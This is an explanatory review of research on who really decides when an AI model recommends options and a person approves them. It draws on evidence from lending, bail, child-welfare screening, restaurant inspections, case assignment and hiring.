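# Who Decides When an AI Proposes the Options: Evidence from Management and Other Settings

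## What it means for a person and an AI to share a decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model ranks, recommends or drafts the options and a person makes the final decision. Some American judges set bail this way, some lenders approve loans with similar help, and managers take advice from models on staffing, stock and strategy. Some systems are predictive models, which estimate quantities such as the chance that a borrower will default. Others are language models, which write text such as a proposal or a plan. Researchers in economics, law, psychology and management have studied who decides in these cases, who is responsible for the result, and whether the decisions get better or worse. Most of their evidence comes from narrow, repeated decisions, because those leave records that someone can check afterwards.

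*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends small businesses several hundred thousand yuan at a time. When a business owner applies, a predictive model analyzes the application and more than 20,000 other variables, including central-bank credit records and the applicant's spending. The model produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the report, spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, and files the final decision. She may change any of the terms. Since July 2024, the company has explicitly included the default rate of recently approved loans in its evaluations of loan officers.

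The officer decides, in the sense that nothing happens until she files. But she starts from figures she did not work out, and she cannot recheck 20,000 variables in half an hour.

### Who controls which step

A decision can be divided into four steps: finding the options, ranking them, choosing one, and answering for the result. At the Zhejiang lender, the model does most of the finding and ranking, the officer chooses, and she answers to her employer if the borrower defaults. Other organisations divide these steps differently. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which an AI drafted investment advice, a human banker had the final say over that advice, and the customer then decided what to do with the money.

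Finding the options is the easiest step to overlook. A loan officer who dislikes the proposed amount can type another, so the model's control of this step limits her little. A manager who receives three market-entry plans from a language model is more limited, because she will consider a fourth only if she thinks of it herself.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, treats authority as attached to single actions, so an organisation may let one party propose or recommend, another approve, and another execute or stop. An organisation's rules can also give weight to a model's output. If a bank requires written reasons for every departure from a model's score but none for following it, the score gains a kind of authority that the bank never formally gave it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) makes this point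 about organisations in general, and places responsibility with the people who set up, run and oversee the arrangement.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for this, developed for organisations staffed by people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. In their model, a subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one to a boss, who may also look into them, though this takes time. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. In that case the subordinate has real authority, although the boss keeps all her formal authority.

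The arithmetic is short. Let E be the chance that the boss informs herself and e the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. A boss who manages to look into one case in five, with a subordinate who is always informed, therefore leaves four decisions in five to him. Let B be the boss's payoff from her favourite project, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected payoff is

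E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of informing herself.

A little more checking is therefore worth B × (1 − eα) to her. If the subordinate is always informed (e = 1) and his favourite option is worth 90% as much to her as her own (α = 0.9), checking gains her only a tenth of B. The better the advice, the less reason she has to check it, so rubber-stamping it may be rational. According to Aghion and Tirole, overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates.

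Most of this still applies when the subordinate is a model. α then measures how closely what the model predicts matches what the organisation wants. Aghion and Tirole also argued that authority motivates a subordinate to gather information, which is harder to apply here because a credit-scoring model has no motivation.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a test that an outsider can use to tell whether a person's signature on a decision means anything. The person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass the case upwards. The Zhejiang officer seems to pass this test, at least on paper, though an officer with the same job description would fail it if given only two minutes per file.

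### From advice to delegation

Arrangements differ in how much they leave to the model. At one end, a person asks for advice only when she wants it. In the middle, a recommendation arrives with every case, and the person must accept or override it. An override is any final decision that differs from the recommendation. Her permission to override is her discretion, which an employer can widen or narrow. At the far end, the organisation delegates the decision by letting the model's output take effect automatically, for one case or for a whole class of cases.

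*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), a proposal for how organisations might set this dial, puts the whole range into one formula:

final figure = w × (AI's figure) + (1 − w) × (reference figure).

The reference figure comes from an independently validated process. When w is 0, the organisation ignores the AI, and when w is 1, it delegates fully. The formula suits decisions about amounts and quantities better than hiring or firing, which can't be done in part.

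Organisations also move along the range in both directions. The Zhejiang lender relied on loan officers until 2020, then let its model alone decide every application, and in mid-2023 brought officers back. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer offset high risk with a high price, and it refused so many applicants that the business no longer grew as the company wanted.

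Some researchers use the term co-agency for the middle of the range, where a person's judgement and a model's judgement both shape one decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) contrasts co-agency with systems that route each case to either the person or the machine, so that only one of them produces the final judgement. *Humans and Technology* (Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon, 2021) describes an earlier, related concept, "conjoined agency", which it sorts into four forms, separating the development of a procedure from the selection of an action within it. The line between co-agency and delegation is less firm than these definitions suggest, because an officer who accepts every recommendation has delegated the decision even if the organisation chart assigns it to the officer.

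### How studies measure who decides

The override rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because a researcher can often compute it from an organisation's own records, but it requires some care about which cases to count. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) compares caseworkers' placements of households in emergency shelter or transitional housing with a decision tree's recommendations. A caseworker can move a household up to transitional housing only if the tree recommended shelter, and down to shelter only if it recommended transitional housing, so each direction needs its own denominator. If the tree recommends transitional housing for 10 households in 100 and caseworkers move 5 of them down, they have made downward overrides in 5% of all cases but in half of the cases where one was possible.

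A low override rate does not prove that the model determines the decisions, because the person might have chosen the same thing without it. To separate influence from agreement, researchers sometimes measure the weight a person gives to advice. They ask for the person's own figure, show the recommendation, then record the final figure. A loan officer who would have lent 200,000 yuan, sees a recommendation of 300,000 and settles on 270,000 has moved 70% of the way to the recommendation, so the weight is 0.7. This is hard to measure in practice because few workplaces ask anyone to write down a first judgement before opening the model's report.

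Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising whether decision-makers see the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at bail hearings received the output of the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. This simple predictive tool scores arrestees on nine factors drawn from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. Judges' decisions agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where they saw it and 69.9% of cases where they did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. A researcher who had only the override rate, 24.5%, could not have estimated this effect.

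It is harder to establish whether the decisions improved. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, distinguishes three questions that people conflate: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its prediction as advice. A tool can predict well, and better than a judge, but change no decisions if judges disregard its advice.

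There is also a gap in the data, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done if released on a signature. Randomisation helps here as well. Let p be the share of arrestees who would behave well if released. The judge's error rate is

(p − share released who behaved well) + share released who did not.

Nobody knows p, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The trial can therefore show whether the recommendation made judges more or less accurate, but not how accurate they were. This assumes that the recommendation affected arrestees' behaviour only through the judge's decision. The trial never let the instrument decide alone, so for that case Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower limits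 on the difference in error rates.

An experimenter can randomise how much freedom people have to override a machine's recommendation, instead of who sees it. Costello, Down and Mehta did this with firms that extend trade credit. Every lender saw the recommendation, and half had extra freedom to depart from it. This design isolates the effect of that extra freedom, which is closer to the question a manager faces once the software is installed.

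Even without an experiment, researchers can compare what happened with what would have happened if the recommendation had been followed. Chen and colleagues calculate the profit on each loan as the officer granted it and estimate the profit on the model's terms. According to a presentation of the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, they scale the money lent, the interest and the repayments by the ratio of the two loan amounts. This assumes that a borrower who repaid 300,000 yuan would have repaid 500,000 in the same proportion, which is doubtful if the officer cut the loan because she feared the borrower would not repay the larger amount. For loans the model would have refused, the researchers must also assume where the money would have gone. The sample, 18,490 of the 28,198 loans approved in 2024, contains no applicants whom an officer turned away, so the comparison does not measure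 whether officers were right to refuse them.

Judging a single override takes even more information. Campagner and colleagues sort cases by whether the person's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. If the person was right at first but the model and the final decision were wrong, the person relied too much on the model, which is called over-reliance or automation bias. If the model was right but the person was wrong both at first and in the final decision, the person rejected good advice. Telling these cases apart requires a correct answer to compare them with, which usually exists for a diagnosis but usually doesn't for a corporate strategy.

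### Research on leaders

Managers and executives appear in this literature mostly as respondents. For *AI-Driven Leadership*, Sacavém, de Bem Machado and colleagues (2026) searched two large journal databases in February 2026 and kept 84 studies of AI in leadership and managerial decisions. They label 30 as quantitative, 22 as qualitative, 8 as mixed and 24 as conceptual. The conceptual studies, more than a quarter of the total, offer a framework or an argument but no new data. The rest include a survey of nurse leaders' readiness for AI, interviews with healthcare leaders in Sweden about triage software, and a study of what kindergarten principals expect from AI. The benefits mentioned most often are faster and more accurate or objective decisions.

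Those reports are weak evidence on decision quality. The quantitative studies mostly find associations, and a well-run firm may both adopt AI early and decide well for reasons unrelated to AI. Interviews can reveal how a tool changed a meeting or whom people now consult, which the bail trial could not, but they cannot show what the same leader would have decided without the tool. Sacavém and colleagues wanted to build theory, so they extracted no effect sizes and did not formally assess bias, and they included only open-access articles. Their review is a good guide to the questions people have asked about leaders and AI. To learn how AI affects decisions, one has to turn to studies of loan officers, judges and caseworkers, and then consider how far the results apply to leaders.

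### Four views

Some researchers and practitioners would leave the final decision to managers, who have private information (relevant facts that the model lacks) and are accountable for the results. Others would have managers follow the model's recommendation in most cases, arguing that the model predicts better than managers do and that their overrides tend to do more harm than good. A third group would divide the work, giving the model the decisions or steps it handles better and leaving the rest to people. A fourth group argues that the model already decides in practice, because the people with formal authority seldom have the time, information or incentive to choose anything else.

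## The case for leaving the final decision to managers

People who hold this view can accept that a model predicts better than a manager on average, but they argue that a manager may have good reason to overrule it in a particular case. A model relies on the variables in its data and is designed for a target that its builders chose, and its output is unreliable when the data are poor. A manager may know a fact that isn't in any database, may have to pursue other aims, and may notice when a score makes no sense for the case. If she can only object, someone who usually knows less about the case has to weigh her objection against the score. On this view, she should therefore have the final say.

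### The broken leg

The standard example for this argument comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist has an equation that uses facts such as age and academic field to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, and it gives a probability of 0.90 for Professor X. If the family doctor then mentions that Professor X has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the equation.

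The equation doesn't account for the broken leg because the weight of each fact in a statistical model comes from past cases in which it occurred, and broken legs are so rare that the sociologist's sample contains none. A person doesn't need such cases to know that a broken leg makes it hard to walk. Collecting more data only partly solves the problem, because there are a great many kinds of rare event, such as a customer being about to lose its biggest contract or a supplier's owner being seriously ill.

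The broken leg argument is narrower than one the psychologist Gordon Allport made in the 1940s. Allport held that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Taken literally, that would rule out most uses of statistics on individuals. The broken leg argument is only that a manager who starts from the model's figure should be free to drop it when she learns something decisive.

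The broken-leg example is persuasive partly because anyone can verify the injury and its effect is nearly certain. A manager's impression that an applicant was evasive is harder to verify, and its implications are less certain. The example also applies better to a formula with fixed inputs than to a language model, which can take account of the broken leg if somebody types it in. With a language model, the argument covers only information the manager has not entered or cannot put into words.

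### Assigning cases in Peru

Much of what managers know privately is about their own staff. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which penalises firms for violations, team leaders normally decide which legal analyst handles each case. In 2023 the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a large backlog and built an algorithm to assign the cases. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment on this change with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

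The algorithm, an optimisation program, shuffled the cases into 100 possible allocations that spread them evenly, selected the cases that each analyst would have time for, and kept the allocation expected to complete the most cases by the end of December. A randomly chosen group of analysts, 56 in the final sample, received the resulting lists. For the other 39, the agency erased the algorithm's lists and asked managers to distribute the same cases as they saw fit. Managers were not allowed to override the first group's lists, so the experiment tested delegating the decision to the algorithm rather than using it to advise managers.

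Analysts finished 44% of the manager-assigned cases on time and 38% of the algorithm-assigned ones. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered the on-time rate by 5 percentage points. Their main preregistered prediction was that it would help. The estimate is fairly uncertain, since about 7% of 1,000 random reshuffles of analysts between the two groups produced a gap at least as large. They found no difference in fines or appeal outcomes.

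The likely reason is that managers gave hard cases to experienced people. In the managers' group, a case on an experienced analyst's list was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a case on a less experienced analyst's list. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points. The shortfall in finished cases was about 1 point for simple cases and 9 or 10 for complex ones. Another version of this calculation gives a smaller difference between simple and complex cases, which could easily be chance.

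Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the result to managers' tacit knowledge, such as of writing quality and reliability under pressure. That may be part of the explanation, but the researchers got analysts' years of experience from the agency's own records, so a better algorithm could have used them too. The design probably also helped the managers by giving them fewer analysts than usual to consider. And before the work began, the agency dropped 7 of the 46 lists meant for managers to fill but only 2 of the algorithm's 58, which makes the two groups somewhat less comparable.

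The agency also tried a lighter use of the same software, which showed suggested completion dates on a random subset of cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points. The gain was about 5 points where managers had assigned the cases and close to zero where the algorithm had, but the samples were too small to establish that the two gains differ. This use is closer to what the view recommends, because the software supplied information and the managers kept the decision.

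### Sales as well as repayment

A model can also predict its target well even if that target is only part of what the organisation wants. The Zhejiang lender, for example, also wanted to grow.

The trade credit experiment gives some evidence on what people do with such aims. Firms that let business customers pay weeks after delivery are in effect lending to them. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 such firms, with nearly 500,000 customers in total, that subscribed to a credit-scoring service. The service's predictive model, a neural network, estimated whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. From 30 November 2018, a random half of the firms also had a slider to raise or lower the limit, and an invitation to use their "expertise and private information".

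The slider mattered because most of the firms used the service's report to document their loan approvals, and some allowed little or no departure from it. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report, so an employee could disagree with the model and still have a report that matched the decision. The firms were not tied to the model before they had the slider, though, since their lending already differed from the recommended limits by 62% on average.

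Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more at the firms with the slider. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports larger declines in credit risk. These firms made many small cuts in lending and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Nearly all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, on which the service had little data. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to repayment. This fits the broken leg argument well, but suggests that discretion becomes less valuable as models get more kinds of data.

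Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the firms with the slider did worse on repayment, but their total sales orders grew by 68% more than those of the other firms. Costello and colleagues suggest that the firms with the slider knowingly took on risk to win business, while the model had been trained only to predict late payment. This is plausible, but the order figures cover whole firms, so we can't tell whether the new orders came from the customers who received more credit. A difference of 68% after two months is also surprisingly large.

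Training the service's model on profit, as a supporter of automation might suggest in response, would work for a firm that can say in advance how much risk it would accept for a new order. Supporters of managerial discretion doubt that many organisations can do this, particularly when the acceptable risk varies by customer.

### Noticing a faulty score

Software also breaks. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a predictive model at its child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The model scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal reaches 18, the system labels the investigation mandatory, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county later discovered that a fault had been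 feeding wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers accepted for services more than half of the cases whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

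The staff could do this because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned the job before they had the model. We don't yet know whether people who have only ever worked with a score would do as well, which matters for any organisation now training its first such recruits.

Even these experienced staff investigated more than half of the families that the fault had wrongly flagged. The study was also retrospective, and its benchmark was the corrected score, which is the same model's output with the right inputs. The study is therefore good evidence that people can compensate for a broken model, but weak evidence that they can improve on a working one.

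### What managers say they want

Managers mostly want to keep the larger share of the decision. In *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021) found that managers would accept a machine having about 30% of the weight in a joint decision with people.

Some later figures are higher. *Trust and AI weight* (2025) put similar questions to MBA students in south China, more than half of whom were managers. On average, 111 students gave AI 42% of the weight in a hiring decision, and another 210 gave it 49% in evaluating employees' performance. Before answering, the students read a worked example that gave the person and the AI 50% each. This could have pulled their answers upwards, so they may not be more open to AI than the earlier managers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* cites a finding that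 87% of managers expect mixed human-machine decisions to become the dominant form.

These preferences are not evidence about the quality of decisions. Suppose a manager and an AI each estimate the same quantity, neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated. The weight on the AI's estimate that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

manager's average squared error ÷ (manager's average squared error + AI's average squared error).

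If the manager and the AI are equally accurate, the AI should get 50% of the weight. A weight of 30% is right only if the AI's average squared error is about 2.3 times the manager's. The students could not have worked out the right weight, because the scenario did not tell them how accurate the AI was. Their answers instead correlated with their general trust in AI (0.55 and 0.56).

Research on managers who are reluctant to use AI supports the same conclusion. *How to encourage managers to adopt AI for decision-making*, a summary of this research from ESCP, a business school, groups 18 factors behind the reluctance under familiarity, psychology, demography and personality. A manager's age or temperament may explain why she distrusts a model, but neither makes the model less accurate. Managers also have a personal stake, because any weight they give to AI reduces their own influence over the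 decision.

### Having information and using it well

The main weakness of this view is that managers can have private information and still use it badly. They may misread what it implies, give it too much weight, or use their discretion to do someone a favour. Boston's restaurant inspectors had plenty of local knowledge, but their overrides of a model did not improve results.

In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm's lending decisions earned 10.2% more profit than those of human underwriters, with default rates 6.8% lower. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse than the algorithm on risky and complicated loans, where they should have done best if the case for human judgement is right. The gap was also wider at approval thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with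 the lender's. These findings do not contradict the trade credit result, in which people adjusted an algorithm's figure rather than competing with it, but they show that people do not always decide hard cases better than an algorithm.

The way people disagree with an AI may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by information systems researcher Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically rather than accept them automatically.

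A manager who catches every real broken leg can still do harm by overriding the model too often. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and two of its ten mistakes involve a decisive fact that only the manager knows. If she overrides only those two, 92 decisions are right. Suppose she also overrides some of the other 98 on hunches that are no better than chance. The model was right in 90 of those 98, so most of these overrides turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Three such overrides are enough, on average, to make her less accurate than the model alone.

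## The case for following the model's recommendation

The harm that frequent overrides can do is the core of the opposing view. When a person overrides a model on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right. The net effect of her overrides on the number of right decisions is therefore

number of overrides × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1).

A manager who overrides the model gains something only if she is right more than half the time when they disagree, even though the model is generally the better predictor. Supporters of following the model accept that she will sometimes be right, as when she knows about a broken leg that isn't in the model's data. But they think this is rare enough that an organisation should keep her discretion narrow and expect a strong reason for each override.

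### Meehl's comparison

Meehl's 1954 book introduced the broken-leg example to this debate, but its main finding favoured formulas. Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in her head, from statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. About 20 studies had compared the two by then. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, once a statistical error in one of them is corrected.

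In a typical study, from 1943, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They had each student's aptitude score and school grades, along with personality scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and school grades predicted women's college grades about as accurately as the counsellors did, and men's more accurately.

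Grove later collected 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. To count as clear, a difference had to be about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and their experience made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at the US Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

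Grove and Meehl also use these results against the broken leg argument. The expert and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so experts would beat the formula overall if they were right in most of their disagreements with it, but they don't.

Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in this reasoning. Even if most disagreements arise because experts weigh ordinary facts badly, these could hide a smaller number of real broken legs that the experts judge correctly. Grove and Meehl therefore advise experts to override a formula only in clear-cut cases, though they knew of no study that had tested this advice. The 136 studies also compared two ways of making a prediction, so they do not show how well experts use a formula's output once they have seen it.

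### Why consistency helps

A formula treats the same facts the same way every time, and people do not. Suppose a loan officer has a sensible rule for estimating the risk of default, but her mood and the previous applicant push each estimate up or down by 5 percentage points at random. Then

her average squared error = her rule's average squared error + the variance of the random part,

and the random part adds 25. A formula that merely copied her rule would be more accurate than she is, although it would contain nothing that she doesn't know.

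Grove and Meehl note that formulas often do very well even when they weight all the facts equally, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from consistency rather than from finely tuned weights. Tuning still helps, since properly weighted formulas did best in the 136 studies. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of hiring, reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which machine learning should add most where human decisions are noisy and biased.

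Food inspections are a good example of such noise. The Counter, a food news site, describes research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel in which inspectors cited an average of 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, though the restaurants they visited later were presumably no cleaner.

A consistent formula that is wrong repeats the same mistake in every similar case, as in Allegheny County. The argument from consistency is also weaker for language models, which can give different answers to the same question.

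### Restaurant inspections in Boston

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) analyses a pilot that Boston's inspections department ran in February and March 2016, in which people saw a model's recommendations but were free to ignore them. Most of the detailed figures come from an earlier draft with the same title by the same team (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues).

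The department's 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit every establishment in their area at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them, so it mattered a good deal which restaurants they chose. For each two-week period, the inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more complex one, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The city put the top choices from all three rankings on one list, in random order, and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told them that its data team had added some restaurants, but not that an algorithm had picked them.

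The city gives each violation 1, 2 or 5 points, with 5 for risks such as insufficient refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. Those that only the complex algorithm ranked there averaged 5.0 points more, and those that only the simple algorithm ranked there averaged 4.9 more. Either algorithm would thus have led inspectors to the equivalent of one more 5-point violation per visit. The sample was too small to show that the two algorithms were equally good, since the true difference between them could plausibly be about 4 points in either direction. Still, a city could have had most of the benefit using only a spreadsheet of old inspections.

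The inspectors lost most of that benefit because they preferred their own choices. They visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had ranked highly, but only 27% of the complex algorithm's picks and 29% of the simple one's. Nearly all the inspectors had this preference. They made 171 visits to restaurants that only they had ranked highly. If they had swapped 50 of these for restaurants that only an algorithm had picked, they would have found about 250 more points' worth of violations, provided the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited.

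Glaeser and colleagues looked for several other aims the inspectors may have had. When asked afterwards, inspectors most often said that the list ignored distance. But an unvisited restaurant from an algorithm's ranking was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. The inspectors' picks had gone 181 days since their last inspection, against 165 and 153 days for the algorithms' picks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inspectors didn't find more of the serious violations either. They seem to have relied on rules of thumb, such as treating older restaurants, chains and seafood places as riskier. Their picks had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the complex algorithm's picks.

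Kim and colleagues are a little kinder to the inspectors in the published version. They accept that the inspectors overrode the list partly to serve other aims, but still find that the inspectors did not substantially improve on it overall.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were, so inspectors may have visited the dirtiest-looking of the algorithms' choices, which would make the algorithms look better than they are. The restaurants they visited did not rank noticeably higher on the algorithms' lists than on their own, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Second, the department asked inspectors to list restaurants in the order they meant to visit them, not to predict violations. It told them to put the riskiest first, but if they also allowed for travel, the comparison understates how well they can predict violations.

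Boston used data to target inspections for a few more years and then went back to its old system. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments, some of which had tried similar pilots. All of them gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go. In one department described in the draft, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used the recommendations.

### Hiring and lending

Hiring should suit human judgement better than choosing restaurants, because managers can interview the applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test, and an algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red from their answers. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test began stayed about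 25% longer. The longer stays were valuable because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an override whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They divided the total by the largest number of overrides possible with those applicants and vacancies. The rate averaged 22% but varied a lot between managers.

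Managers with higher override rates made worse hires. Workers hired by a manager whose override rate was one standard deviation above average stayed in the job for about 6% less time than those hired by an average manager at the same location with similar applicants. A manager may override often because she learns a lot from interviews, or because she has favourites or poor judgement. If good information were the main reason, managers who override more should make better hires.

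This comparison is between managers, so it cannot show that any particular override was a mistake. A second test comes closer by comparing applicants whom a manager first passed over, but who got a job at the same place in a later month, with those hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, which could be chance. Managers therefore seem to have gone wrong mainly when they hired applicants rated red, the lowest rating.

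Hoffman and colleagues examined whether managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who overrode the model's recommendations more often hired faster workers.

The biggest problem is that the data do not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire is wrongly counted as an override. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this should happen less often. They also warn against applying the result to more complex jobs, where a manager's impressions may be more useful. The managers in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

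Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms that find the same pattern limit discretion, particularly for managers who override often, or give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. They cite a theoretical result by the economist Alexander Frankel that, under some conditions, the best policy is to cap the number of overrides. A cap would still let managers override in the occasional case where they know something decisive that the model doesn't, but they would have to save their overrides for the cases they feel surest about.

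The car loan experiment in *Rise of the Machines* is much larger, with 140,000 randomly assigned applications, and randomisation avoids most of the doubts that apply to the hiring study. The algorithm's loans defaulted less and carried higher interest rates, so the lender did not have to give up income to get safer loans. But the experiment compared human underwriting with full automation, so it doesn't show what the underwriters would have done with the algorithm's recommendation in front of them. The underwriters also worked from guidelines that simplified the risk factors, so some of the gap may reflect those guidelines rather than the underwriters' judgement.

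### Algorithm aversion

In a set of experiments in 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found one reason people reject models' advice even though models are often better. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake, which the psychologists called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

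This is a serious problem for any workplace model, because even a very good one makes visible mistakes. A manager who handles ten cases a day with a model that is right 90% of the time will see about one error a day. It is much harder for her to tell how many errors she would have made without it.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. They did so without knowing how the algorithm worked.

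The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion after people had seen an algorithm err, whereas Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from another person. They also found that people gave too little weight to advice in general. A manager who receives a model's recommendation is mainly weighing it against her own opinion, and people tend to favour their own opinions whether the advice comes from a person or an algorithm.

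The Boston inspectors' behaviour fits this explanation well. They did not know that an algorithm had chosen the extra restaurants, and they reportedly liked the idea of using data, yet they still went mostly to restaurants they had picked themselves. An organisation therefore cannot expect to solve the problem just by making the model seem less like a machine.

### What a single target leaves out

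One objection is that these studies score decisions on a single target, and managers may have been protecting something else. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) made this point about their own results in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, an earlier version of the Boston study. They wrote that the findings did not imply that inspectors were making poor decisions, because inspectors might care about fairness as well as violations. Both algorithms were more likely than the inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which some inspection departments are sensitive about.

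Similar evidence comes from Chicago, where the health department used a predictive model to schedule restaurant inspections. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined how long it took to find critical violations and whether the restaurants' customers benefited equally. It found that the model treated inspections unequally, which a count of detected violations would not reveal.

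The data can also unintentionally narrow what a model targets. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) describes a study of New York restaurants by Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas, in which online reviews reflected problems that customers can notice, such as pests and spoiled food, but revealed little about many less visible ones. A model that relies heavily on reviews may send inspectors to the wrong restaurants. Past inspection records also partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was. If restaurants learn that only those with bad records get visits, the others have less reason to stay clean.

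These are good objections to following a model blindly, but they support overrides only if the overrides serve the aim the model neglects. In Boston, the researchers checked distance, overdue visits and the severity of violations, and found little benefit. They did not run an equivalent test for deterrence. The difference in cuisine is the best evidence that inspectors' choices protected something the algorithms did not account for, but it is ambiguous, since the inspectors may just have had a habit of visiting older restaurants and chains.

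A city worried that the algorithm picks restaurants of certain cuisines too often could limit the share of visits that go to any one type of restaurant and let the algorithm choose within that limit. Removing cuisine from the data would not be enough, because the simple algorithm used only past violations and still picked more of these restaurants. A fixed limit would also apply to every inspector and leave a record that others could check. When an inspector skips a restaurant on the list without explanation, others can't tell whether the reason was fairness or a long drive.

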